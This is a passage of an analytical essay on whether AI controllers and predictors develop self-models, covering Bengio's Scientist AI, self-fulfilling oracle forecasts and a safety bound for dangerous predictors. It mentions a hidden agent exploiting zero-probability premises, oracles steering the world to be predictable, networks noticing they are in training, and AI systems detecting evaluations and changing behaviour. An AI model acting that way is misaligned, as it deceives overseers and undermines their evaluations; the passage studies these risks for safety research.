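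Adding a self-model also creates problems. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that has to choose between $5 and $10. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10, and its model may give no sensible answer about what would happen if it did. Some reasoning procedures can then conclude that taking the $10 would be worse, and so take the $5. Bengio and colleagues guard against the same problem with zero-probability premises in the Scientist AI. If a question has such a premise, every answer fits the training objective equally well, so a hidden agent could choose one that suited its goals.

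Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) extend the theory of AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Such an agent starts out uncertain about both itself and the rest of the world, and learns from what it does. This can help when other agents run similar algorithms, because its choice is then evidence about theirs.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the advantage. Two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. But if the other agent makes the same choice with probability p, cooperating earns an average of 3p points and defecting earns p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two agents that expect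 to match each other can earn 3 points each instead of 1.

A policy model is useful here because similar agents are present, not because the agent controls a body. The plasma controller likewise had a use for one when it had to share the plasma with a controller that anticipated its choices. Meulemans and colleagues studied idealised agents, so their work does not show that an ordinary controller would develop such a model when it met another controller.

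### Do body models grow into fuller self-models?

The case for treating body models as harmless starts with what a controller's task and data contain. The theorems discussed earlier require at most information relevant to what the controller regulates or to its goals, so none of them implies that a controller that models its coils must also model its overseers. The plasma network also could not have learned about its overseers, because its simulator contained magnetic fields, currents and delays but no people.

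Separate kinds of information can also stay separate in use, as in the gripper's observer, which worked with any policy. Bengio and colleagues expect that developers could distil a more powerful general system into narrow scientific ones that keep its ability to generalise but contain information only about their own fields.

The opposing argument applies to systems that learn from broad data and can discover whatever improves their predictions. Such a system's body and computer are both parts of the world it learns about, and its training objective doesn't limit it to modeling the arm. It may predict the arm's failures more accurately if it also models the software that drives the arm, the engineers who update that software and their reasons for doing so. Byrnes's concession that a system may benefit from information about how it formed its beliefs also supports this argument.

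It may also be hard to keep the relevant information out. A reader of Byrnes's first post recalled that a company where they had worked removed personal details from its customer data to a legal standard, but staff later found they could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people. Information can also leak from a system's own operation. Byrnes mentions timing faults, and LawZero, the research organisation developing the Scientist AI, has discussed whether the noise that engineers add inside a neural network could reveal to the network that it is in training. If so, selecting the data carefully would not be enough.

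Even a system that only makes predictions must allow for its own influence to predict the world accurately if people act on its forecasts. Suppose depositors read an oracle's forecast of a run on their bank. If it publishes a 20% chance, most of them stay calm and the chance is 20%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are correct, but the second leaves less uncertainty. On average squared error, a common measure of accuracy where lower is better, the first scores 0.16 and the second scores 0.01. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) warns that evaluating oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable in this way.

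The 2025 Scientist AI avoids the problem by answering as if nobody would read its forecast. The forecast is then accurate for a world where nobody reads it, rather than the one where people use it. LawZero has since changed its approach. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that a good estimator must be able to understand what its own estimates would cause, but must have no preference among those consequences. They propose asking it hypothetical questions, such as how likely a bank run would be if it answered 20%, and how likely if it answered 99%.

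Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this version in detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Training must be *consequence-invariant*, meaning it never rewards or selects a predictor because of what its answers bring about. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect. The predictor can therefore hold information about its own influence, but under Byrnes's definition it could not mark that influence as its own.

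The paper's safety argument depends on a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones at any given level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If one in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied the fraction by at most a thousand, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. The bound follows from R and C, but their sizes would depend on a concrete design that does not yet exist.

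The bound also does not cover agents that people build around the predictor. Consequence-invariance excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a system for bringing about preferred states of the world. The plasma controller learned this way, though in a simulator. Developers could not train a Scientist AI in the same way, but it could check the controller's commands.

The bank example supports only part of the claim that self-models grow. To forecast a run, the oracle needs to know what would follow from each answer it might give, but it does not need to predict which answer it will give. Similarly, a controller can predict the effect of a voltage without predicting which voltage it will choose next. A model of its own policy would help the oracle if today's best forecast depended on how depositors expected it to answer tomorrow. Knowledge of its developers would help if their reactions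 affected the outcome. Both conditions are common for a system that advises people on many subjects, but neither arises for a controller whose commands affect only a plasma.

Language models learn that they are AIs from text and later training, without first having to control a body. Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite growing evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. A robot running on such a model would have knowledge of being an AI before it learned anything about its own arm.
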